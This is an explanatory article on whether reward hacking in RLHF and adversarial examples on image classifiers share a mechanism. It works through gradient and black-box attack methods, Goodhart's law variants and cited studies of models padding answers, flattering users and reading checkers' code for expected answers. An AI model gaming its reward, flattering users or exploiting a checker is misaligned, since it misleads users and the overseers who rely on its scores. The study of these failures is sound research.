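# Whether reward hacking and adversarial examples share one mechanism

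## What are reward hacking, adversarial examples and Goodhart's law?

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal without achieving the goal itself. An adversarial example is an input selected to make a trained model misjudge it, often an ordinary input with a small change. Researchers study reward hacking mostly in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers want, and adversarial examples mostly in robustness, which aims to keep models accurate on unusual or hostile inputs. Both involve a search for high scores on an imperfect measure, a situation economists know from Goodhart's law. Researchers disagree on whether the two share a single mechanism.

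In this debate, the *true objective* is what the designers want, which they usually cannot write down or measure in full. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that a search or training process optimises. For example, a school's true objective might be educated pupils, and its proxy might be their exam results.

### The panda and the gibbon

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave what has become the standard illustration of an adversarial example. They showed a picture of a panda to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and it labelled the picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person, the added pattern looks like coloured static rather than a gibbon. The network,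 given the pattern alone, labelled it "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence.

Finding the pattern takes one calculation. Every network of this kind has a cost, written $J$, which measures how wrong its answer is for a given picture and its correct label. The *gradient* of the cost with respect to the picture is a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry, in the definition that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses, gives the local rate of change when that one value moves and all the others stay fixed. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel makes the network's answer worse, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. The change to add to the picture is then

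$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights (the numbers that training has set) and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the cost. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was .007, which matches the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the *fast gradient sign method*. Ordinary training uses a gradient too, but it adjusts the weights to lower the cost, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it.

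Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can do so much, using a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so at $\epsilon = .007$ the total moves by roughly 1,050 times the average weight size. The damage comes almost entirely from finding the right pattern of changes, rather than from their size. Random static of the same strength has almost no effect on average, because its upward and downward pushes on the total cancel.

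The method's speed also made *adversarial training* practical. This defence trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, with the correct labels attached. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misread 89.4% of attacked handwritten digits before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or higher. When the adversarially trained network did misread a digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

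Here, the true objective is the label a person would give the picture, and the proxy is the classifier's score. The two agree closely on ordinary photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but fails on other inputs. Such inputs are usually called *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on.

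### The model that flatters

With reward hacking, the training process itself does the searching. A language model that answers questions is, in the terms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), a *policy*: a rule that turns situations or prompts into actions or outputs. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers rely on human judgments, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They began with a policy that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, and then ran a loop:

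1. Human raters read a post with two summaries of it and choose the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.
2. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each summary a single number, and the gap between two numbers encodes the odds that a rater would pick one over the other. A gap of zero means even odds; a gap of one means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring summary.
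3. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards whatever scored well.

Developers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's summaries and go round again.

The score that the policy receives in step 3 contains a correction. Stiennon and colleagues used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

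where $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the policy from which training began. If training has made a summary ten times as probable as it was at the start, the policy loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, from its score. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and so the correction is known as the *KL penalty*. It discourages the policy from settling on a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for wanting this: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

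One such error concerns length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this and four other biases with pairs of answers written to differ in one respect. For a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, the plain answer lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The padded version makes the same points with talk of jogging for 30 minutes daily and cortisol levels, and the flattering version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The models tested were reward models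 and general language models acting as judges. They favoured the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs. Across all five biases, they disagreed with most human raters 39.4% of the time.

A policy finds these openings during training without being shown them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward during RLHF in three settings. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models. This casts doubt on the idea that the reward model had captured helpfulness in any detail.

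Flattery grows in the same way, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In an invented example, a user holds a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with the user 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. The reward model scores agreement one point higher. The best policy then agrees about 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 93% with $\beta = 0.25$. Lowering $\beta$ raises the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how far the search has moved outputs away from those the system would ordinarily produce, and a modest bias in the scores then makes agreement the dominant answer.

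One such case became public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

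Length and flattery may not be the same kind of error. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, which suggests that the error comes partly from the raters, whose preference the models had learned correctly. Raters also don't reward flattery everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons and found that the chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

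Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly at the same task on new ones. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward-hacking policy, by contrast, does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is wrong. If training continues after performance on the true objective starts to fall, the result is *overoptimisation*. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in their summaries, which raters liked more after light training against the reward model but less after heavy training.

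### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on university audits. Lambert applies both wordings to RLHF.

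The older wording is more useful here because it specifies that a regularity breaks down. On ordinary answers, a high score from the reward model goes with human approval, and training puts pressure on that regularity. The panda example also fits, with some stretching. On ordinary photographs, the classifier's label goes with what a person sees, and the attacker's search applies the pressure. The fit is loose because Goodhart had in mind people and institutions that change their behaviour in response to a policy, which photographs don't do.

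Fitting Goodhart's law is only a weak similarity between reward hacking and adversarial examples. A school that drills its pupils for the exam also fits the law, and no neural network is involved. The law describes an outcome without specifying its cause, so later writers have split it into four variants with different causes.

### Three meanings of "one mechanism"

People who call reward hacking and adversarial examples the same phenomenon may be making any of three claims, which call for different evidence.

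The two have the *same form* if both can be described as one optimisation problem, in which a search raises a learned score while a limit keeps it near its starting point. The limit is $\epsilon$ in the panda attack and the KL penalty in RLHF, so the formulas are clearly somewhat alike. Mathematics can settle this claim without experiments. A derivation that turned one problem into the other without losing anything important would support it. A mismatch in what the search changes would count against it, since the attacker alters a single picture while training alters the probabilities of every answer to every prompt. Showing that the two have the same form would prove little by itself, because route planning and investment also involve maximising a score within limits.

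Reward hacking and adversarial examples have the *same cause* if one property of trained networks makes both possible. One candidate is the network's reliance on *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but that someone can change without changing what a person sees. Another is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The best evidence would be an experiment that changed such a property and found that both weaknesses rose or fell together. Adversarial pictures often work on networks of different designs, but finding that the same hacks work on many reward models would be weaker evidence of a shared cause, because two reward models trained on the same raters' choices could share a bias towards length only because of the data. Evidence against a shared cause would come from reward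 hacks in which the suspected property is absent. For example, a policy rewarded by word count will write long answers, even though a word count has no hidden features.

Reward hacking and adversarial examples have the *same remedy* if a defence against one works on the other. An obvious test is to harden a reward model with adversarial training, train a policy against it, and measure the policy with a *gold reward*, a stronger reward model or judge that stands in for the true objective. The claim gains support if the policy keeps improving for longer than it would against an ordinary reward model, and loses support if the reward model withstands altered inputs but the policy still pads its answers and flatters users. Stopping optimization early would not be a fair test, because it helps with almost any misuse of a proxy, including drilling students for an exam.

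A defence against reward hacking can appear to work while causing other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with an added penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped, although its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared without the length penalty. The model had switched from exploiting one flaw in the reward to exploiting another, which an experimenter who measured only length would have missed.

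Reward hacking and adversarial examples could share a form without sharing a cause, and a shared cause would make a shared remedy likely but not certain. Adversarial training on pictures, for example, relies on being able to reuse labels. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change by .007, so the trainer can give the new picture the old label. This doesn't work for written answers, because an edit as small as inserting the word "not" can make a correct answer false, so someone has to judge the edited answer again.

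The answer determines whether robustness research is also alignment research. OpenAI has recommended adversarial examples to researchers as a concrete safety problem on which they can make short-term progress. If the remedies for adversarial examples also work against reward hacking, researchers can apply more than a decade of attacks, defences and tests developed on image classifiers to the reward models that shape language models. If the two problems share only their form, theorists can use each other's proofs, but engineers have to build new defences for reward models. If the causes differ as well, making a classifier that no attacker could fool would not help developers build a chatbot that tells users when they are wrong.

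## Are attacking an input and training on a proxy the same optimisation problem?

An attack on a picture and a run of RLHF are easier to compare in one notation, where $x$ is whatever the model scores (a picture or a written answer) and $r(x)$ is its score.

### The two problems side by side

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a maximisation. The attacker has an input $x$ and a set of permitted changes $d$, and wants the change that raises the score most:

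$$\max_{|d| \le \epsilon} \; r(x + d)$$

When the target is a classifier, $r$ is the loss $J$. The fast gradient sign method takes one step towards the solution. Stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the input back inside the limit after each one.

RLHF maximises an average instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

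$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}$ means the average over the policy's own outputs. The solution, which gave the percentages in the flattery example, is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is one line of algebra that rewrites the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

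The two problems are most alike when $\beta$ is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs the starting policy can produce. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring output every time, even if the reward is perfect. RLHF is then a search for one $x$, like an attack with no limit on $d$.

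Both are also special cases of a wider problem, which is to find the distribution of inputs with the highest average score, within some limit on how far it can be from a starting distribution. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats ordinary adversarial training this way, with a limit on how far inputs move. Limiting the KL divergence instead gives RLHF. At this level of generality the two have the same form, but that form isn't specific to learned rewards. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula for the best policy is the same when the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct, which a simple program can do for many maths problems. We therefore can't tell from the form whether a neural network's flaws are to blame.

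### A linear example

In one simple case, the two problems match exactly. Each output $x$ is a list of numbers, and the proxy is a weighted sum of them, $r(x) = w \cdot x$. The starting policy draws each number independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $x \sim N(0, I)$. The true objective is also a weighted sum, $v \cdot x$, where $v$ has length 1. The proxy's weights are $w = v + e$, where the error $e$ has length 3 and is at right angles to $v$, so the squared length of $w$ is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$.

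The starting probability of an output is proportional to $e^{-|x|^2/2}$. RLHF multiplies this by $e^{w \cdot x/\beta}$, and completing the square gives

$$e^{-|x|^2/2}\; e^{w \cdot x/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-|x - w/\beta|^2/2}$$

So the trained policy is $N(w/\beta, I)$. Training has moved the whole cloud of outputs by $w/\beta$ and left its shape alone.

If an attacker can change an output by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, the best change is a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of $w$, because the gradient of $w \cdot x$ is $w$ everywhere. (The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this attack as "Fast Gradient $L_2$". The sign method generally moves in a different direction, because it changes every number by the same amount.) If $\epsilon = \sqrt{10}/\beta$, the step is exactly $w/\beta$, so training the policy gives the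 same distribution as attacking each of its starting outputs.

The proxy rises by $w \cdot w/\beta = 10/\beta$ and the true objective by $v \cdot w/\beta = 1/\beta$. Nine tenths of the apparent gain is error, but the true objective never falls, however strongly training optimises the proxy. It can fall only if something penalises large movements. Suppose the true objective penalises extreme outputs by $0.05|x|^2$ and the proxy omits this penalty. The true gain is then $1/\beta - 0.5/\beta^2$.

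| $\beta$ | Length of shift | KL divergence | Proxy gain | True gain, no cost | True gain, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12.65 | 80 | 40 | 4 | −4 |

With the cost included, the true gain peaks at $\beta = 1$, falls to zero by $\beta = 0.5$ and becomes a loss at lower values. This is overoptimisation, and a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

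The proxy gain in the table is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention an RLHF experiment on language models that found roughly this relationship, and say their Bayesian account did not yet explain it. The relationship follows from the algebra in the linear example, but language models are neither linear nor Gaussian, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

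The cost term is an assumption, and a true objective can fall without one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies environments with a finite number of situations and actions. In these environments, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a shape with flat sides. Training on the proxy may move the frequencies in a straight line until they meet a side, where they have to turn and follow it. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is wide enough, the new direction can lower the true reward. In 19.3% of the paper's experiments on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell. The angle between $v$ and $w$ in the linear example is also wide, about 72 degrees, but the outputs there can move forever without meeting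 a side.

The number of dimensions doesn't affect any of the gains in the table, but it strongly affects how large the shift looks. If each output is a list of 150,000 numbers, about as many as in a small colour picture, a typical output vector has a length of about 387. At $\beta = 1$ the shift has a length of 3.16, less than 1% of that, yet the average output after training scores higher than 99.9% of outputs did before. With only two numbers per output, a typical length is about 1.4, and the same shift would be obvious.

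### Goodhart's curse

Researchers had connected the two problems before most of this mathematics was applied to language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that learned reward functions may be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples", and that a reward function with extremely high values along even one dimension may be open to hacking. In 2017, a reader named Sören Mind said outright that the two problems are the same, in a comment on an article about "Goodhart's curse".

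The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for a combination of Goodhart's law and the *optimizer's curse*, a result from decision theory about choosing between uncertain estimates. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates the optimizer's curse with ten possible actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and the estimates of their value are typically off by \$2. The other five lose \$20 each, and their estimates are typically off by \$100. None of the estimates is biased, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because a large overestimate outweighs a small real advantage. Yudkowsky claims that an AI maximising a proxy $U$ for human values $V$ will similarly seek out places where $U$ is too high, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone.

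Arbital concedes that nobody had convincingly written down the conditions under which this happens, and gives a counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Suppose $U$ and $V$ follow a joint bell curve and tend to rise together. Picking the highest $U$ leads to overestimating $V$, but it is still the best available way to get a high $V$, and it works well.

Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, tried to explain why Garrabrant's case is harmless and the AI case isn't. Human values, on this account, depend on high-level features of the world, and the AI estimates those features with a neural network. The AI can then adjust the state of the world, which is the network's input, until the estimates are high. Mind called this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". The claim comes with conditions:

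- The proxy must depend on learned, high-level features. Garrabrant's two variables have no such features to exploit.
- The input must have many dimensions, as it does where adversarial attacks work.
- Without a flexible input, the curse can still arise if there are many candidates to choose from and the noise in their scores is unbounded while the quantity of interest is bounded. The candidates that look best are then mostly the ones with the most noise.

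The linear example supports the second condition only in part. Optimising a flawed proxy can do just as much damage in two dimensions as in many. With many dimensions, the damage can come from a change too small to notice, which is typical of adversarial images but less so of reward hacking, where a padded answer, for example, is visibly longer than a plain one.

Mind also suggested that picking the best of $n$ candidates is a kind of evolutionary search through the input space, while an attacker would follow the gradient. The linear example supports this. In that example, selection and gradient attacks push in the same direction, but selection soon needs too many draws to push very far. Drawing about 750 outputs from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score produces, on average, the same shift as training at $\beta = 1$. Matching $\beta = 0.5$ would take several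 billion draws, whereas an attacker with the gradient just takes a step twice as long.

Mind offered no derivation or experiment. The first condition limits the claim to proxies that a network has learned, which excludes a reward that counts words. For learned proxies, whether the two problems are the same depends on several differences between the searches that the linear example leaves out.

### What the shared form leaves out

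| | Gradient attack on a picture | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | One input | The policy's weights, and so its answers to every prompt |
| What limits the search | Distance from the original input | KL divergence from the starting policy |
| Whether it uses the gradient of the score | Yes | No |
| The right answer | Should stay the same | Should improve |

**Gradients.** This is the least important difference. To improve a policy with weights $\phi$, the basic reinforcement learning method estimates

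$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[(r(x) - b)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) set out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Here $J$ is the policy's average reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. The update makes answers that beat the baseline more probable. It needs only the score of each answer, and never asks how the score would change if the answer changed slightly. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason: text comes in discrete units, so the objective has no gradient to follow through the words.

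Attackers sometimes lack the gradient too. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers using only queries. They sampled noisy copies of a picture from a Gaussian distribution centred on it, had the classifier score each copy, and moved the centre towards the copies that scored well. Their estimate of the direction to move is the formula above, with the Gaussian as the policy and no baseline. For 99.2% of test pictures, they made the classifier give a wrong label they had chosen at random in advance. The median attack took 11,550 queries. This attack also weakens the distinction between changing an input and changing a policy, because the attacker adjusts a probability distribution, although it is a very simple one used for a single picture.

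*Reward Under Attack* (2026) places the methods on one scale. It tests reward models for mathematical reasoning first with small edits, then with gradient-based search, and then with ordinary reinforcement learning.

An attacker can optimise a single input, but a policy's weights serve every prompt, so a change that exploits the reward model on one prompt also alters the answers to others. Training also reinforces only what the policy produces. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 sampled answers, while an attacker with access to the gradient can use it to search for the exploit directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that an agent acting in an environment can produce the reward model's inputs only through its actions, whereas most attackers of classifiers can supply any input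 they like.

Training on a proxy and attacking an input limit the search in different ways. The KL divergence between a trained policy and its starting policy depends on the probabilities they assign to outputs, not on how similar those outputs are. If the starting policy gives a certain answer one time in a million, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8, whether the answer is one word away from a common one or about another subject. The attacker's limit is on how much the pixels change, so it allows a picture of a panda with faint static added, even though no camera would produce that pattern.

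The two limits therefore favour different exploits. Suppose a policy always produced the same string of 100 nonsense word-fragments, each with a one-in-50,000 chance under the starting policy. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would be about 1,080, so the reward model would have to overrate the string enormously to offset the penalty. Padding and flattery are already common in the starting policy's answers, so they add little to the divergence. A policy trained with a KL penalty should thus tend to exploit the reward model with fluent, ordinary-looking text, which fits the length and flattery biases that researchers have found. The prediction is weaker where developers drop the penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues report some recent projects have done for tasks with rule-based rewards.

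The choice of limit on the adversary also changes what counts as a defence. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) compares classifiers trained against two kinds of adversary. One moves the training examples, and defending against it is closely related to adversarial training. The other faces a limit from the family of measures that includes KL divergence, so it can make some training examples count for more but can't alter any of them. The paper cites an earlier result that defending against this second adversary yields the same classifiers as ordinary training. A guarantee against one type of search therefore may not carry over to the other, even though the two problems have a similar mathematical form.

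The two problems differ in whether the right answer should change. Mądry and colleagues keep the label fixed while the attacker changes the picture, so any change that makes the classifier switch labels is an error by definition. In RLHF, the policy is supposed to find better answers, so a rise in the reward may reflect a real improvement, an exploited flaw, or both. The linear example shows how hard it is to tell these apart using only the proxy. A step of length 1 along the error $e$ raises the proxy by 3 and leaves the true objective unchanged, which makes it a pure adversarial example. A step of the same length along $w$, the direction training takes, raises the proxy by almost the same amount, 3.16, but also raises the true objective by 0.32.

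Some searches have features of both columns of the table. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, wanted to design better proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials using only records of past experiments. The usual method trains a network to predict how good a design is, then follows the network's gradient to a higher-scoring design. This works like a gradient attack, but the aim is a design that is actually better. The method often finds designs that "fool" the network instead, and *RoMA* (2021), on the same problem, also describes such designs as adversarial examples.

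Trabucco and colleagues adapted their defence from adversarial training. During training, they took 50 gradient steps from recorded designs to find ones the network might overrate, and trained it to score those lower. Their method performed best on four of seven tasks, so robustness methods can work even when a search aims to improve the true objective. They had to change the defence, however, because the designs found by the gradient steps had no known correct value. The training instead lowered the scores of those designs and raised those of the recorded designs to compensate.

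Ackermann and colleagues replaced the fixed label with a weaker assumption, that the true reward changes only gradually. Answers that are close together must then have similar true rewards, so a proxy that scores two of them very differently must be wrong about at least one. Their theory links reward hacking to sharp peaks in the proxy, where small changes to an answer greatly change its score. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on school maths problems, with a second language model as the judge. The policy's gradient grew steeper just as the true reward collapsed, and penalising steep gradients prevented the collapse.

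The theory assumes a Gaussian policy, like the one in the linear example, and a measure of distance between answers, which is hard to define for text. It also doesn't cover errors that change only gradually between similar answers. If a reward model adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, neighbouring answers never have sharply different scores, but the policy can still pad its answers and make them worse for the reader.

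## Which variants of Goodhart's law cover each failure?

A reward model that adds a little to the score for every extra sentence is wrong in a different way from a classifier that faint static can mislead. Goodhart's law covers both, so distinguishing them requires dividing the law into kinds of failure. The standard division comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands an earlier list by Garrabrant. The paper uses *regulator* for whoever relies on the proxy, $G$ for the true objective, and $M$ for the proxy.

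### The four variants

**Regressional.** The proxy is the true objective plus random error:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Cases with a high $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and an error that raises $M$, so $G$ is usually lower than $M$ suggests. If a developer trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a small test, some of its lead is luck. The same thing happens in the linear example without the cost term, where most of the proxy's gain was error.

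Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because no proxy is exact. It is also mild, since a higher $M$ still brings a higher $G$ on average. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is hardly Goodhart's law, because the proxy was already imperfect and optimising it makes it no worse.

In **extremal** Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy is a simplification that fits only familiar cases, just as a straight line may fit only a short stretch of a curve. The cost term in the linear example works this way. When each output has two numbers, the term averages 0.1 for the starting policy, and training at $\beta = 0.25$ raises that average by 8.

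The relationship between the proxy and the goal can also change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2019) gives a case from reinforcement learning, in which an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles, repeatedly hitting the same reward blocks instead of following the track.

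In **causal** Goodhart, the regulator changes something, rather than choosing among existing cases, and the change raises the proxy without advancing the true objective. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything. A language model might similarly raise its reward by writing longer answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to credit length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.

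**Adversarial.** A second agent, with goals different from the regulator's, causes the failure. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy includes a quantity $X$ that has nothing to do with the goal, and the agent exploits it:

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad\qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

Here $R$ is the regulator and $A$ is the agent. The agent looks for cases where $X$ and its own goal are both high. Suppose a video site ranks videos by predicted quality, and its model gives some credit for long titles. If a seller puts long titles on advertisements and short ones on everything else, the site will promote the advertisements. Long titles had no connection with advertising until the seller acted.

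In another variant, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

The word "adversarial" in "adversarial example" describes the input, regardless of who supplied it. The fast gradient sign method finds the same input whether an attacker or the classifier's own developer runs it. The shared word is therefore no evidence that adversarial examples and adversarial Goodhart are the same idea.

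### The attacked panda

When someone is actually attacking a classifier, the case fits the adversarial variant. The classifier's owner is the regulator and the attacker is the second agent. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes an opponent who knows the victim's model well enough to select cases it handles badly. In one example, an attacker copies a machine-learning model and then uses the copy to evade the original.

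The adversarial label identifies who caused a failure but not how it happened. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, a hostile agent produces extremal effects, makes regressional ones worse, or intervenes causally. Vika found the adversarial variant hard to place because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the true objective. An attack can therefore be both adversarial and extremal.

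The panda is a case of extremal Goodhart in the sense that the static moves the picture out of the region where the classifier's score was reliable. It is an odd case because the altered picture is almost identical to the original, and leaves that region through a small change in an unusual direction. Its score isn't extreme either, since a clear photograph of a gibbon could also get 99.3%.

The causal label fits about as well, because the attacker manipulates the measure by changing pixels that affect the score but not what the picture shows. Someone who searched a large album of unaltered photographs for the highest "gibbon" score would probably find a gibbon. The failure appears when the searcher edits pictures instead of choosing among them. Manheim and Garrabrant use that distinction to separate causal failures from regressional and extremal ones.

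### Training on a flawed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the four variants to RLHF with measurements to hand. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score, the gold reward, rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the average gold reward followed

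$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\beta$ is a fitted number rather than the weight of the KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two terms as different variants. The proxy's score grows faster than $\alpha d$, and they attribute the gap to regressional error. They expect the $\beta$ term, which brings the gold reward down again, to be mostly extremal. They argue that if the error is independent of the gold reward and follows a bell curve, the gold reward must keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. The fall must therefore come from another variant or from error that doesn't meet those conditions. They did not run an experiment to separate these two possibilities, so the extremal label is a reasonable interpretation rather than a finding.

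Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of the variants, which shows how hard the labels are to separate. Overvaluing long answers is an extremal failure if longer answers really are better within the range the reward model saw in training but stop being better beyond it. It is a causal failure if length only accompanied quality without causing it. A causal error should also appear in answers of ordinary length, and Stiennon and colleagues' reward model suggests that it does, because it undervalued edits that shortened ordinary summaries.

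Flattery fits the extremal variant even less well, because it comes partly from the raters and so appears on familiar text too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that what people choose can differ from what they want, but they couldn't measure the difference in their experiment, because the gold reward was correct by definition.

### Is the policy an adversary?

Gao and colleagues write that the adversarial variant occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy". They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

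Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, use "adversarial" much more broadly, for any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective. Their example is a model that RLHF has made agreeable, which goes along with an unclear request instead of questioning it. In that case, they write, "the training signal itself acts as the adversary." They also apply the label to AI agents that read a checking program's source code to find the answers it expected. Those agents had prompts telling them to hack, so they come closer to having a rival goal than an ordinary chatbot does.

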